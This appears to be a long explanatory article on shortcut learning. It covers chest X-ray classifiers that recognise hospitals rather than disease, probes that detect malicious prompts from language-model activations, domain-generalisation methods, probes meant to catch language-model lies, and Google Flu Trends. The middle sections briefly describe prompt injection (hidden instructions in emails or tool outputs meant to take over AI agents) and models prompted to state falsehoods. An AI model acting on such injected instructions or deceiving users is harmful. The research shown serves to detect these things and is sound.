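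They then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from one region and one research team. These networks also did well on internal tests and poorly on the other dataset. However, the negative Spanish images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, at different times.

DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. They tried simpler models, which did no better on the outside data. The two datasets also differed in how they defined COVID-19, because the published images probably showed visible disease while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But performance still dropped when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

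To find out what the networks were using, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained a generative adversarial network to make negative X-rays look positive and the reverse. In this method, a generative network alters images and a second network tries to detect the alterations. The generative network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of COVID-19, but it also changed the markers and the image borders.

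They tested two of these clues by editing images:

- Swapping the left or right markers between a positive and a negative image multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million, and divided the odds for the positive one by about 280. At most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect.
- Moving a negative patient's shoulders up to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

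These edits are stronger evidence than the maps because they change the suspected cause, which lets researchers measure its effect. But the published numbers come from individual examples and do not measure how much of the overall score came from markers or shoulders.

DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that doctors probably rarely or never used such models in the clinic, since they usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

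### Diagnosis with the lungs hidden

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, ran a negative control similar to the random-number control in the reaction-yield dispute. They blacked out the centre of each X-ray, which hid most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify which of four collections the image came from. The AUC was at least 0.92 for every pair of collections. One of the four was the COVID-19 repository, so a network could score well on diagnosis by recognising which collection an image came from.

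They then trained networks to pick out the COVID-19 images, still without the lungs, and tested them with negative images from a collection not used in training. The AUC was 0.68, 0.62 or 0.36, depending on the collection, and was lowest for a set of children's X-rays. The networks had probably learned what the other two negative collections looked like, and so classed the children's images as COVID-19.

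Maguolo and Nanni describe an earlier study in which Narin and colleagues combined 50 COVID-19 images from the repository with 50 healthy ones from the same children's collection and reported 98% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation. Castiglioni and colleagues, who assembled their own positive and negative images, obtained an AUC of only 0.80.

Such problems were common. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed 61 adequately documented papers that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course, and judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use. Sixteen of the papers used the children's collection as a control group. Its patients were between one and five years old, so a model could do well by telling children from adults, but the papers often didn't mention the patients' ages.

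Only 13 of the 61 papers reported testing on external data, meaning data collected separately from the training data. In one of these, the "external" data included images the model had trained on. Roberts and colleagues blame "Frankenstein datasets", which people assemble from other public datasets and release under a new name, so the same image can appear in both training and test data.

### External tests

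External tests exposed the shortcuts in the pneumonia and COVID-19 studies, but the results of such tests can be hard to interpret. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network on NIH images and tested it at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Its average AUC was lower at Stanford than on NIH images for the same diseases (0.824 compared with 0.857), but higher in Hanoi (0.893 compared with 0.829). The Hanoi labels came from the consensus of five radiologists and were probably more accurate than NIH's, which software had extracted from reports.

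AUC can also hide a practical failure, because it does not depend on the threshold above which the model reports a disease. With the threshold set on NIH data, the network detected 42% of patients with fluid in the lungs at NIH but under 1% at Stanford, although its AUC for this condition at Stanford was still 0.83.

A classifier's performance can fall even on new data from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, found that a COVID-19 classifier's AUC fell from 0.76 on its first test set to 0.67 on a second set from the same institution.

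A classifier that relies on a shortcut present at every hospital can still pass a test on images from another hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. Patients who still need a diagnosis do not yet have a drain. Exposing this shortcut requires scoring images without drains separately, whichever hospital they come from.

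DeGrave and colleagues raise the same concern about COVID-19. In both of their datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front. If either was associated with COVID-19 in both datasets, part of the external score could also come from a shortcut.

### Balancing the sources

When Zech and colleagues gave both hospitals the same pneumonia rate, the internal and external AUCs were almost equal, at 0.739 and 0.732. Balancing the rates made the internal score a better predictor of the external one, but it did not clearly improve the network, since the networks trained on one hospital's data had scored 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana. Even with equal rates between hospitals, rates can still differ between the wards and the emergency department.

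Balancing is impossible when every ill patient comes from one source. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this also rules out methods that train a network to ignore the source, because removing all information about the source would remove all information about the diagnosis. These methods can work when the association is weaker. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that was trained to ignore the direction of the X-ray beam and did better than a standard classifier at an outside hospital.

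Collecting the positive and negative images in the same way prevents some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks designed to detect particular shortcuts and found differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images of COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. This test does not cover other shortcuts, such as markers or the patient's position.

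### Cropping the image to the lungs

Removing everything outside the lungs gets rid of corner markers and shoulders, but not differences in contrast, sharpness or image compression, which affect the lungs as well. Zech found that the hospital can be identified from most regions of an image, which suggests that the lungs alone would be enough to identify it.

*Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) also reports troubling signs of shortcuts, even when the images came from better sources and were cropped to the lungs. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a study by Bassi and Attux in which dataset bias remained even though the network focused on areas that radiologists considered relevant.

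Cropping can also lower the internal score. *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images* (Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and Moro-Velázquez, 2020) compared three ways of preparing more than 79,500 images. The version restricted to the lungs gave the least accurate results, at 91.5%, but the easiest to explain. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from shortcuts outside the lungs, though cropping can also remove useful medical information.

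### Saliency maps as a check

Roberts and colleagues recommend saliency maps to show how a model reaches its predictions. A map can reveal a shortcut with a definite location, such as a metal token. It is much less useful for detecting a shortcut based on a difference in contrast across the whole image, because a network that uses the contrast of the lungs will produce a map that highlights the lungs.

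Chapagai and colleagues tested whether maps can warn of individual mistakes. For each disease the network reported, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest, and whether this distinguished correct reports from false alarms. They compared it with the network's own confidence, meaning how far its score lay above the threshold. The AUCs for separating correct reports from false alarms were:

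| Hospital | Map's concentration on the chest | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

False alarms usually had maps as plausible as those of correct reports. Adding the maps to a confidence-based error detector calibrated at NIH made it worse in Hanoi. Among reports with similar confidence, those with maps more concentrated on the chest were wrong slightly more often at NIH but less often in Hanoi. Much of this reversal probably came from differences in which diseases the network reported at each hospital.

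The study measured only one property of the maps, which concerned errors on single patients. It doesn't rule out DeGrave's approach, in which researchers look through many maps for possible shortcuts and then test each shortcut by editing images. Janizek told the Allen School that a model might seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems became clear only after researchers looked at many.

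### Models pretrained on large collections

Developers now often start from a model pretrained on large collections of medical images, sometimes together with the radiologists' reports, but these collections have biases of their own. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that models can learn to identify the dataset an image came from, and that the traces they use to do this make it harder to transfer a model to other datasets.

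Pedersen and colleagues examined MedCLIP, a model pretrained on chest X-rays and medical text. They trained simple classifiers on its internal outputs without changing the model itself. For collapsed lungs in the NIH data, the AUC was 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on those without. This gap is small, and the drain labels were unreliable. Three of the five images the team inspected had a drain that the automatic labels had missed. In an earlier study that they cite, by Sourget and colleagues, all six of the image-and-text models tested did better on X-rays with drains.

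In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) found that a simple classifier could recover information about an image's source from the outputs of pretrained models. The source labels came from how the dataset's files were organised, so they may not correspond to hospitals. Of three methods for removing this information, the one that removed the most also reduced the models' usefulness the most.

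Pretraining on unlabelled chest X-rays may still help a model work at a new hospital. Bouaziz and colleagues trained classifiers on NIH images and tested them on Stanford's. A network pretrained on unlabelled chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the same kind of network pretrained on everyday photographs. The researchers had no record of how much the results varied between training runs, so chance may explain part of the difference.

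## Malicious-prompt detectors that recognised the dataset

Developers also train simple classifiers on the internal outputs of language models, for example to detect malicious prompts, such as a request for help with a crime or an email with hidden instructions meant to take over an AI agent. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports that such detectors do almost perfectly in cross-validation but much worse on a dataset not used in training. Fomin works at Zenity, a security company, and tested his own detectors.

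Here each example comes from a public dataset instead of a hospital. Seventeen datasets are enough to try methods that look for relationships that stay the same across sources.

### Linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each of its layers, it represents every token by a long list of numbers, the activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a classifier trained on these lists while the language model itself stays unchanged. It calculates

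probability that the prompt is malicious = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b)

where the h's are the activations, the w's and b are numbers learned from labelled prompts, and σ is the S-shaped curve of logistic regression. Fomin took the activations from the last layer, at the last token of the user's message. By that point the model has processed the whole prompt, so the activations can reflect what the prompt asks for, but also its language, length and layout.

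The probe is as simple as the classifier in the brain-scan study, but its inputs are activations from a network with eight billion parameters. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing from a large coefficient on one activation.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public datasets. He merged two that used the same set-up, which left 17. Six contain only malicious prompts, five contain only benign ones (one consists of emails from the energy company Enron), and six contain both. His leave-one-dataset-out test held out each of the 17 in turn. For Llama-3.1-8B the results were:

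| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.996 |
| Separate test sets from six of the same datasets | 0.997 |
| One whole dataset left out at a time | 0.912 |

Across four language models, leaving out whole datasets lowered the AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points compared with cross-validation. The drop in performance varied between datasets. On one mixed dataset, a probe on Llama was 94.5% accurate when the training data included prompts from the same source and 69.1% accurate when it did not. On another, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. A probe on Llama detected 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, but a probe on the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, detected none.

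Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. A left-out dataset may contain a kind of attack that is rare in the others, which would make the task harder for any detector. Accuracy on the two datasets of plainly harmful requests was 71% when Fomin left out one at a time, but 45% when he left out both. The pooled AUC also compares scores from 17 separately trained probes, which may not share a scale, as the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. However, some benign prompts appear in more than one dataset, which makes the test easier than it should be.

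### How much the dataset reveals about the label

A detector that could identify only which dataset each prompt came from would be right about 90% of the time if it always predicted that dataset's more common label. If it ranked prompts by the share of malicious ones in their dataset, its AUC would be about 0.97. Recognising the source is therefore enough to achieve most of the cross-validated score, as ranking patients by hospital was in the pneumonia study. The problem also affects datasets that contain both labels. On five of those six datasets, accuracy was on average 12.5 points lower when the dataset was left out of training. The gap was much larger on the sixth, which is 95% malicious.

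Fomin trained another linear classifier to predict from the activations which dataset each prompt came from. It was right for 89.1% of prompts using the activations themselves and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, here 131,072, of which only about 47 are active for a typical token. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable concept, which researchers can identify by looking at the texts that activate it most.

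### Coefficient retention

Fomin then looked for features whose importance depended on a single dataset. Let wⱼ be the coefficient of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its coefficient when dataset i is missing. The feature's retention is the smallest ratio between them:

rⱼ = minimum over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

If a coefficient is 2.0 with all the datasets and never falls below 1.9 whichever one is left out, its retention is 0.95. If it falls to 0.06 without one dataset, its retention is 0.03. A negative value means the feature switched from being evidence for an attack to being evidence against one, or the reverse.

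Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients on Llama were shortcuts, as were 22 of 50 on Google's Gemma-3-27B. Eight of the 14 were about as common in benign prompts as in malicious ones. The other six separated the two classes well overall, so comparing how often they occurred in each class would not have revealed them as shortcuts. The count depends heavily on the cut-off, ranging from 7 to 28 on Llama for cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.7.

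Low retention is weak evidence of a shortcut. A feature that detects a real type of attack found in only one dataset would also lose its coefficient when that dataset is left out. Coefficients can also shift between features that carry similar information without changing the predictions. Removing the 14 flagged features lowered the probe's average AUC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, so Fomin does not claim that these features cause the gap. His experiments show that the probe could have recognised the dataset and that doing so would have raised its cross-validation score, but not how much of the score came from it.

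### Looking for relationships that stay the same

If a relationship holds in every source, it may be more likely to hold in a new one. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure. They call each source an environment, and assume that for the right set of features S

Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉγ + εᵉ

where only the features in S have non-zero coefficients in γ. The coefficients must be the same in every environment e, and so must the distribution of the error ε, which has to be independent of the features in S. The procedure tests every possible subset of the features for this property, then keeps only the features that belong to every subset that passes. If the environments differ only in ways that leave the process producing the label untouched, and no hidden variable interferes, the features it keeps are very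 probably direct causes of the label. When the environments are too alike to decide, it keeps few features or none.

Testing every subset is impossible for 4,096 activations, since the number of subsets has more than 1,200 digits. A single activation, like a single pixel, is also an unlikely candidate for a cause. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, instead trains a network to build its own features. It looks for a representation Φ of the input and a classifier w on top of it that solve

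minimise the sum over e of Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best possible classifier on Φ in every environment

where Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. This is too hard to solve directly, so the practical version adds a penalty:

minimise the sum over e of [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²]

Here w is a number that multiplies the network's output. If scaling the output up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope is not zero, which adds a penalty. The setting λ controls how much stability matters compared with accuracy.

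Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with two features. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of it:

- X₁ is random noise with variance σ².
- Y is X₁ plus more noise with variance σ².
- X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1.

Suppose σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. An ordinary regression on the pooled data gives X₂ a coefficient of 0.94 and X₁ only 0.06, and its mean squared error is below 1 in both environments. But the best coefficients differ between the environments. Only the rule that predicts Y from X₁ alone is the same in both. Its mean squared errors, 10 and 20, are much larger than the regression's as long as X₂ remains reliable. But if a broken instrument always reports X₂ as 100, the regression will overestimate Y by about 94 on average, while the rule based on X₁ will be unaffected.

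### Training for the worst group

Another approach is to protect the cases in which a shortcut fails. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into groups and minimise the average loss in whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over models the maximum over groups g of the average loss in g

They tested this on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds appeared on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed one on land. A network trained the ordinary way classified 97.3% of test images correctly, but only 60.0% in its worst group, the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. Worst-group training with early stopping, which ends training before the network fits every image, raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%, while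 average accuracy was 93.2%.

Worst-group training needed early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights. Without them, a large network can fit every training image perfectly, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves no worst group to improve. On photographs of celebrities, worst-group training without these restraints reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group, no better than ordinary training. With early stopping, it reached 88.3%.

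The groups have to separate the images that follow the shortcut from those that break it, so someone must already know what the shortcut is. Grouping only by source may not help. Arjovsky and colleagues proved, under mild conditions, that minimising the worst environment's error amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' errors. In their two-feature example, minimising any such average still produces a model that relies on X₂. Fomin's data pose a more basic problem because they contain no malicious Enron emails to put in a group.

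### Removing information about the source

Researchers can also train a network to forget where its data came from. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes a network with two classifiers attached to the same learned features, one for the label and one for the source. Each classifier tries to reduce its own loss, but the training of the shared features aims to

minimise (loss in predicting the label − λ × loss in predicting the source)

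The training algorithm reverses the sign of the source classifier's corrections before they reach the shared features. If this works, the features still predict the label but no longer predict the source.

As with the COVID-19 collections, this cannot work perfectly on Fomin's benchmark. The share of malicious prompts ranges from 0% to 100% across datasets, so even a flawless detector's output would partly indicate which dataset a prompt came from.

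### How the remedies have fared

Fomin tried seven fixes, six on Llama and one on Gemma. The table gives the change in the overall score with whole datasets left out:

| Fix | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Adversarial removal of dataset identity | +0.4 |
| Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of this weighting | −0.5 |
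| Balancing the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Setting the 22 flagged features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of Fomin's seven fixes came close to closing the gap. Deleting the directions that identify the dataset raised accuracy on one collection of email attacks by 21 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify the dataset evidently also help to identify attacks. Fomin did not search all possible settings, and he did not try invariant risk minimisation or worst-group training.

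A much larger comparison did include both. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained 45,900 neural networks on seven collections of images, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods, always testing on a domain left out of training. Average accuracy for four of the nine was:

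| How the researchers chose the settings | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation | Worst-group training | Adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 66.4% |
| Leaving out one training domain at a time | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 61.2% |
| Validation images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 68.2% |

No specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever way they chose the settings. Their version of ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the collections, probably because they used a larger network, varied the training images more and tuned the settings carefully.

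In one collection of handwritten digits, colour predicts the label to a different degree in each domain. When the researchers chose the settings with images from the test domain, invariant risk minimisation reached 70.2% accuracy and ordinary training 58.5%. In practice, nobody has labelled images from the conditions of use to tune on, or they could train on them. When the researchers used images from the training domains instead, the figures were 51.8% and 52.0%. Ignoring colour lowers accuracy in the training domains, so ordinary validation probably ruled out the settings that made the method useful. Leaving out whole domains for validation did not solve this either, and gave 36.3% and 34.2%.

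According to *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the practical version of invariant risk minimization is guaranteed to find the invariant classifier only if there are more environments than spurious correlations, and it can fail even then if each environment supplies too little data. Seventeen datasets may well differ in more than 17 ways, so the guarantee may not apply here. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a model can nearly satisfy the penalty and still behave like an ordinarily trained one on most data from a sufficiently different environment.

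David Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote both the invariant risk minimisation paper and the large comparison, concedes in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that the evidence for the method's superiority "was limited". He still argues that stability across environments is a better guide to truth than probability in one dataset, and blames the method's failure partly on how little information a single label contains. He suggests asking a language model the same question from several perspectives and keeping what the answers share, but reports no experiment. He notes that one model's answers are not independent sources, because they can all repeat the same error in its training data.

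A smaller change is to add a short instruction after the user's message, asking the language model to classify the message as malicious or benign, and to train the probe on the activations at the end of that instruction. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested this on three models with whole datasets left out. The average AUC rose by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on a newer Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen, where the probe was already close to its ceiling.

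Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well, with gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. The benefit therefore seems to come from making the model prepare to classify, not from naming the right criterion. Some of it comes from adding any text, since an irrelevant sentence about the ocean raised the AUC by 1.3 points on Gemma, though not on Llama. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

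### Probes for truth and lies

Researchers have also trained probes to recognise when a statement is true or when a language model is lying. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two early methods and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways, such as from statements to their negations. They also pointed out that many true statements are widely believed, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect widely believed statements instead of true ones.

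Early tests could easily miss this because researchers usually tested their probes on the training datasets or similar ones (*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, 2024). Later transfer tests gave mixed results. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly when a model lied to please the user or when the user expected a false answer.

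von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran a more demanding test. They asked three language models factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This produced 8,916 answers, each labelled by whether it agreed with what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Someone might object that a character who states his own beliefs is not lying, but a user would still receive a falsehood.

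At first every true answer followed the assistant's instructions and every false one followed a character's, so a probe could get them all right by recognising the instructions. The researchers removed this shortcut by placing both answers after the character's instructions. They also built a test in which the right answer to a simple question broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. The AUCs for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B were:

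| Training data | Original instructions | Character's instructions for both answers | Right answer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts stated under orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
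| The researchers' own mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUC near zero means the probe ranked almost every wrong answer above the right one. In ordinary training data, models that tell the truth are also doing what they were asked, and most of the earlier probes had learned to detect obedience. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the related point that a probe fitted only to cases where the model follows its instructions cannot distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer, even when a linear classifier could still recover the truth from the activations.

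The researchers' own probe is an ordinary logistic regression with no special training objective. Its training data resemble those in the first row of the table, with one more topic and a set of questions that the model is told to answer wrongly. The obedient answer to those questions is false, so obedience no longer predicts truth. The questions play the same role as the 56 waterbirds on land in worst-group training, and adding them likewise requires someone to have identified the shortcut.

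The perfect score in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to break that link. The result with the characters' instructions is better evidence, since the probe's training data included no characters. But their results suggest that other shortcuts remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect in all three of their tests for known confounders, yet its AUC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instructions.

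## Google Flu Trends

In November 2008 Google began publishing Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity in the United States from Google searches. Its estimates appeared about a day after the searches, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, needed one to two weeks to publish figures from doctors' reports. Karpatne and colleagues cite Google Flu Trends as a warning. It had done very well in testing, but it missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, and in January 2013 its estimates were more than twice the CDC's.

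Zech could hold out a hospital, and Fomin could hold out a dataset. For Google Flu Trends, the independent groups are flu seasons, and the model is used in future seasons, so nobody can hold out data from the conditions it will face.

### Fifty million queries and four winters

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how researchers at Google and the CDC built the system. They wanted to predict the percentage of visits to doctors that were for influenza-like illness, which the CDC reported each week for nine regions. Their candidate predictors were the 50 million most common search queries in the country. For each one they calculated its share of all searches, by region and week. They then proceeded as follows:

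1. They tested every query alone in every region, which took 450 million models. Four-fold cross-validation trained each model on 96 of the 128 available weeks and correlated its predictions with the official figures for the other 32.
2. They averaged each query's 36 correlations, one for each region and fold, and ranked the queries.
3. They added together the top N queries and chose the N that best fitted the held-out weeks, which was 45. The fit dropped steeply after the 81st query, "oscar nominations".
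4. They fitted a single equation to all 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions):

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

Here P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the combined share of searches for the 45 queries, ε is the error, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The equation has only two coefficients, but outsiders could not examine the model properly because Google kept the list of queries secret.

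Across the nine regions, the model's estimates had a mean correlation of 0.90 with the official figures for the weeks used to fit the model. For 42 later weeks, from March 2007 to May 2008, the mean was 0.97 and the lowest regional correlation was 0.92. Ginsberg and colleagues had kept these weeks out of every earlier step, so the test was free of the leakage that ruined the brain-scan study.

### Searches that follow the winter

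The 1,152 data points came from only four flu seasons, the last incomplete. Any search that becomes more common every winter will correlate with flu over such a period. Of the 55 queries ranked just below the chosen 45, 19 had nothing to do with flu, including some about high school basketball. In *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn from (an External Revision to) Google Flu Trends?*, Santillana, Zhang and colleagues (2014) used a public Google tool to find the 100 searches that best matched the CDC's national figures. Their list includes college basketball standings, wrestling tournaments and spring break dates.

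With so many candidates, some will also match the timing of particular epidemics by chance. Suppose 500,000 of the 50 million queries peak once each winter, in a week that varies at random among ten. About 50 of them, or one in 10,000, will peak in the same week as flu in all four winters. Cross-validation within those winters cannot remove them, because the screening selects queries that do well in every fold. A fifth winter would eliminate about 45 of the 50. Screening on eight winters would reduce the expected number of chance matches to 0.005.

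The test on 2007–08 data was useful evidence against chance correlations. But a search term that simply becomes more popular every winter would also pass such a test whenever flu comes in winter. The CDC supplied no regional figures for weeks outside the flu season, so the researchers could not check the model's summer estimates.

None of the 45 chosen queries was plainly unrelated to flu. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues write in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that the developers weeded out the basketball searches, although in Ginsberg's account the automatic cut-off excluded them. Even without them, the model depended heavily on winter, and Lazer and colleagues call the original system "part flu detector, part winter detector". *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reports that searches about complications such as pneumonia and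 bronchitis made up 48% of the model's search volume. Searches about antibiotics and related diseases such as strep throat made up 28%, and those about flu symptoms only 8%. People also get bronchitis and strep throat in winters with little flu.

### The record after launch

A new strain of flu, H1N1, reached the United States in the spring of 2009. In New York City, flu-like illness rose to 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate for the state peaked at 1.4%. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) reports that the system's estimates of illness above the normal level were 30 to 40 times too low.

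Google released a revised model that September, with about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the original. Searches for flu symptoms now made up 69% of the volume. Cook and colleagues report that the new model's estimates correlated at 0.95 with the official figures for the spring wave, compared with 0.29 for the old model's. But Google had used data from that wave to build the new model, so the 0.95 measures how well the model fit that data rather than how well it could predict new data.

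Olson and colleagues compared how well each version matched official figures in the weeks used to build it and in later weeks. The values are R², here the squared correlation:

| Area | Original model, fitted weeks | Original model, later weeks | Revised model, fitted weeks | Revised model, later weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
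| New York City | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

Even these figures can overstate the system's accuracy, because two curves can rise and fall together while one is far higher than the other. In the 2012–13 season, the national R² was 0.90, but Google's estimate of illness above the normal level was 2.7 times the official one. At the peak, Google estimated that flu-like illness accounted for 10.6% of doctor visits, compared with the CDC's figure of 6.1%.

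That season's errors made headlines, but the model had already been overestimating flu. *The Parable of Google Flu* reports that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, and by more than 50% at times in 2011–12. Google revised the model again in 2013. In *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014), Lazer and colleagues found that the new version was too high in 23 of its first 31 weeks and overestimated the winter peak by about 30%. Google revised the model once more in 2014, then stopped publishing estimates in August 2015 without giving a reason.

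### Explaining the errors

The model's dependence on winter explains its failure in 2009 well. Cook and colleagues found that searches for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking the official figures during the pandemic, while searches for the symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia fell well below what the old relationship implied. The dependence on winter explains the later overestimates much less well, because the revised model relied mainly on searches for flu symptoms and Google had trained it on a spring outbreak.

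Google blamed news coverage for the errors of 2012–13. Copeland, Romano and colleagues argue in *Google Disease Trends* that heavy coverage led worried but healthy people to search for flu. Searches for one of the model's queries had also risen immediately after the *New York Times* printed it in 2008. Google's filters for such spikes were designed for surges lasting a few days, not a whole season.

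Lazer and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause. Google's estimate was already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, before the surge in coverage. They also point out that the revised model had handled the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because Google built that model using data that included the scare and the first months of the pandemic.

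Changes to Google's search service may also explain the errors. According to *The Parable of Google Flu*, Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could increase flu searches without any increase in flu. The timing roughly fits, and searches about flu treatments and about telling a cold from flu closely tracked the system's errors. However, this evidence is only a correlation, and people worried by the news might make the same searches.

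None of these changes would have mattered as much if Google had kept refitting the model. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google updated its models every year, but Copeland and colleagues say the company left the 2009 model alone because it seemed to be working. They published estimates for five weeks around the turn of 2013, which average as follows:

| Source | Average share of doctor visits |
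|---|---|
| CDC | 4.8% |
| Google's model as published | 9.3% |
| The same model retrained on data from 2003 to 2012 | 7.2% |
| Elastic net, with a separate weight for each query | 5.6% |

Retraining would have removed a little under half of the average excess. Elastic net, a regression method that penalises large weights, removed over 80%, though Google chose it after seeing the season whose estimates it had to correct. Santillana and colleagues refitted a similar model every week, using only the official figures available by then. Their model estimated 7.7% for the 2012–13 peak, still too high but much closer to the official 6.1%, and its weights began to adjust two weeks later. It gave almost no weight to searches for the St Louis Cardinals' spring training. The model also gave each query its own weight, so comparing it with Google's does not isolate the benefit of refitting.

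Without Google's query list, outsiders cannot determine how much of the overestimate came from news and how much from changes to the search service. The errors lasted so long because Google did not refit the model, but that does not explain why the relationship between searches and flu changed.

### Testing forward in time

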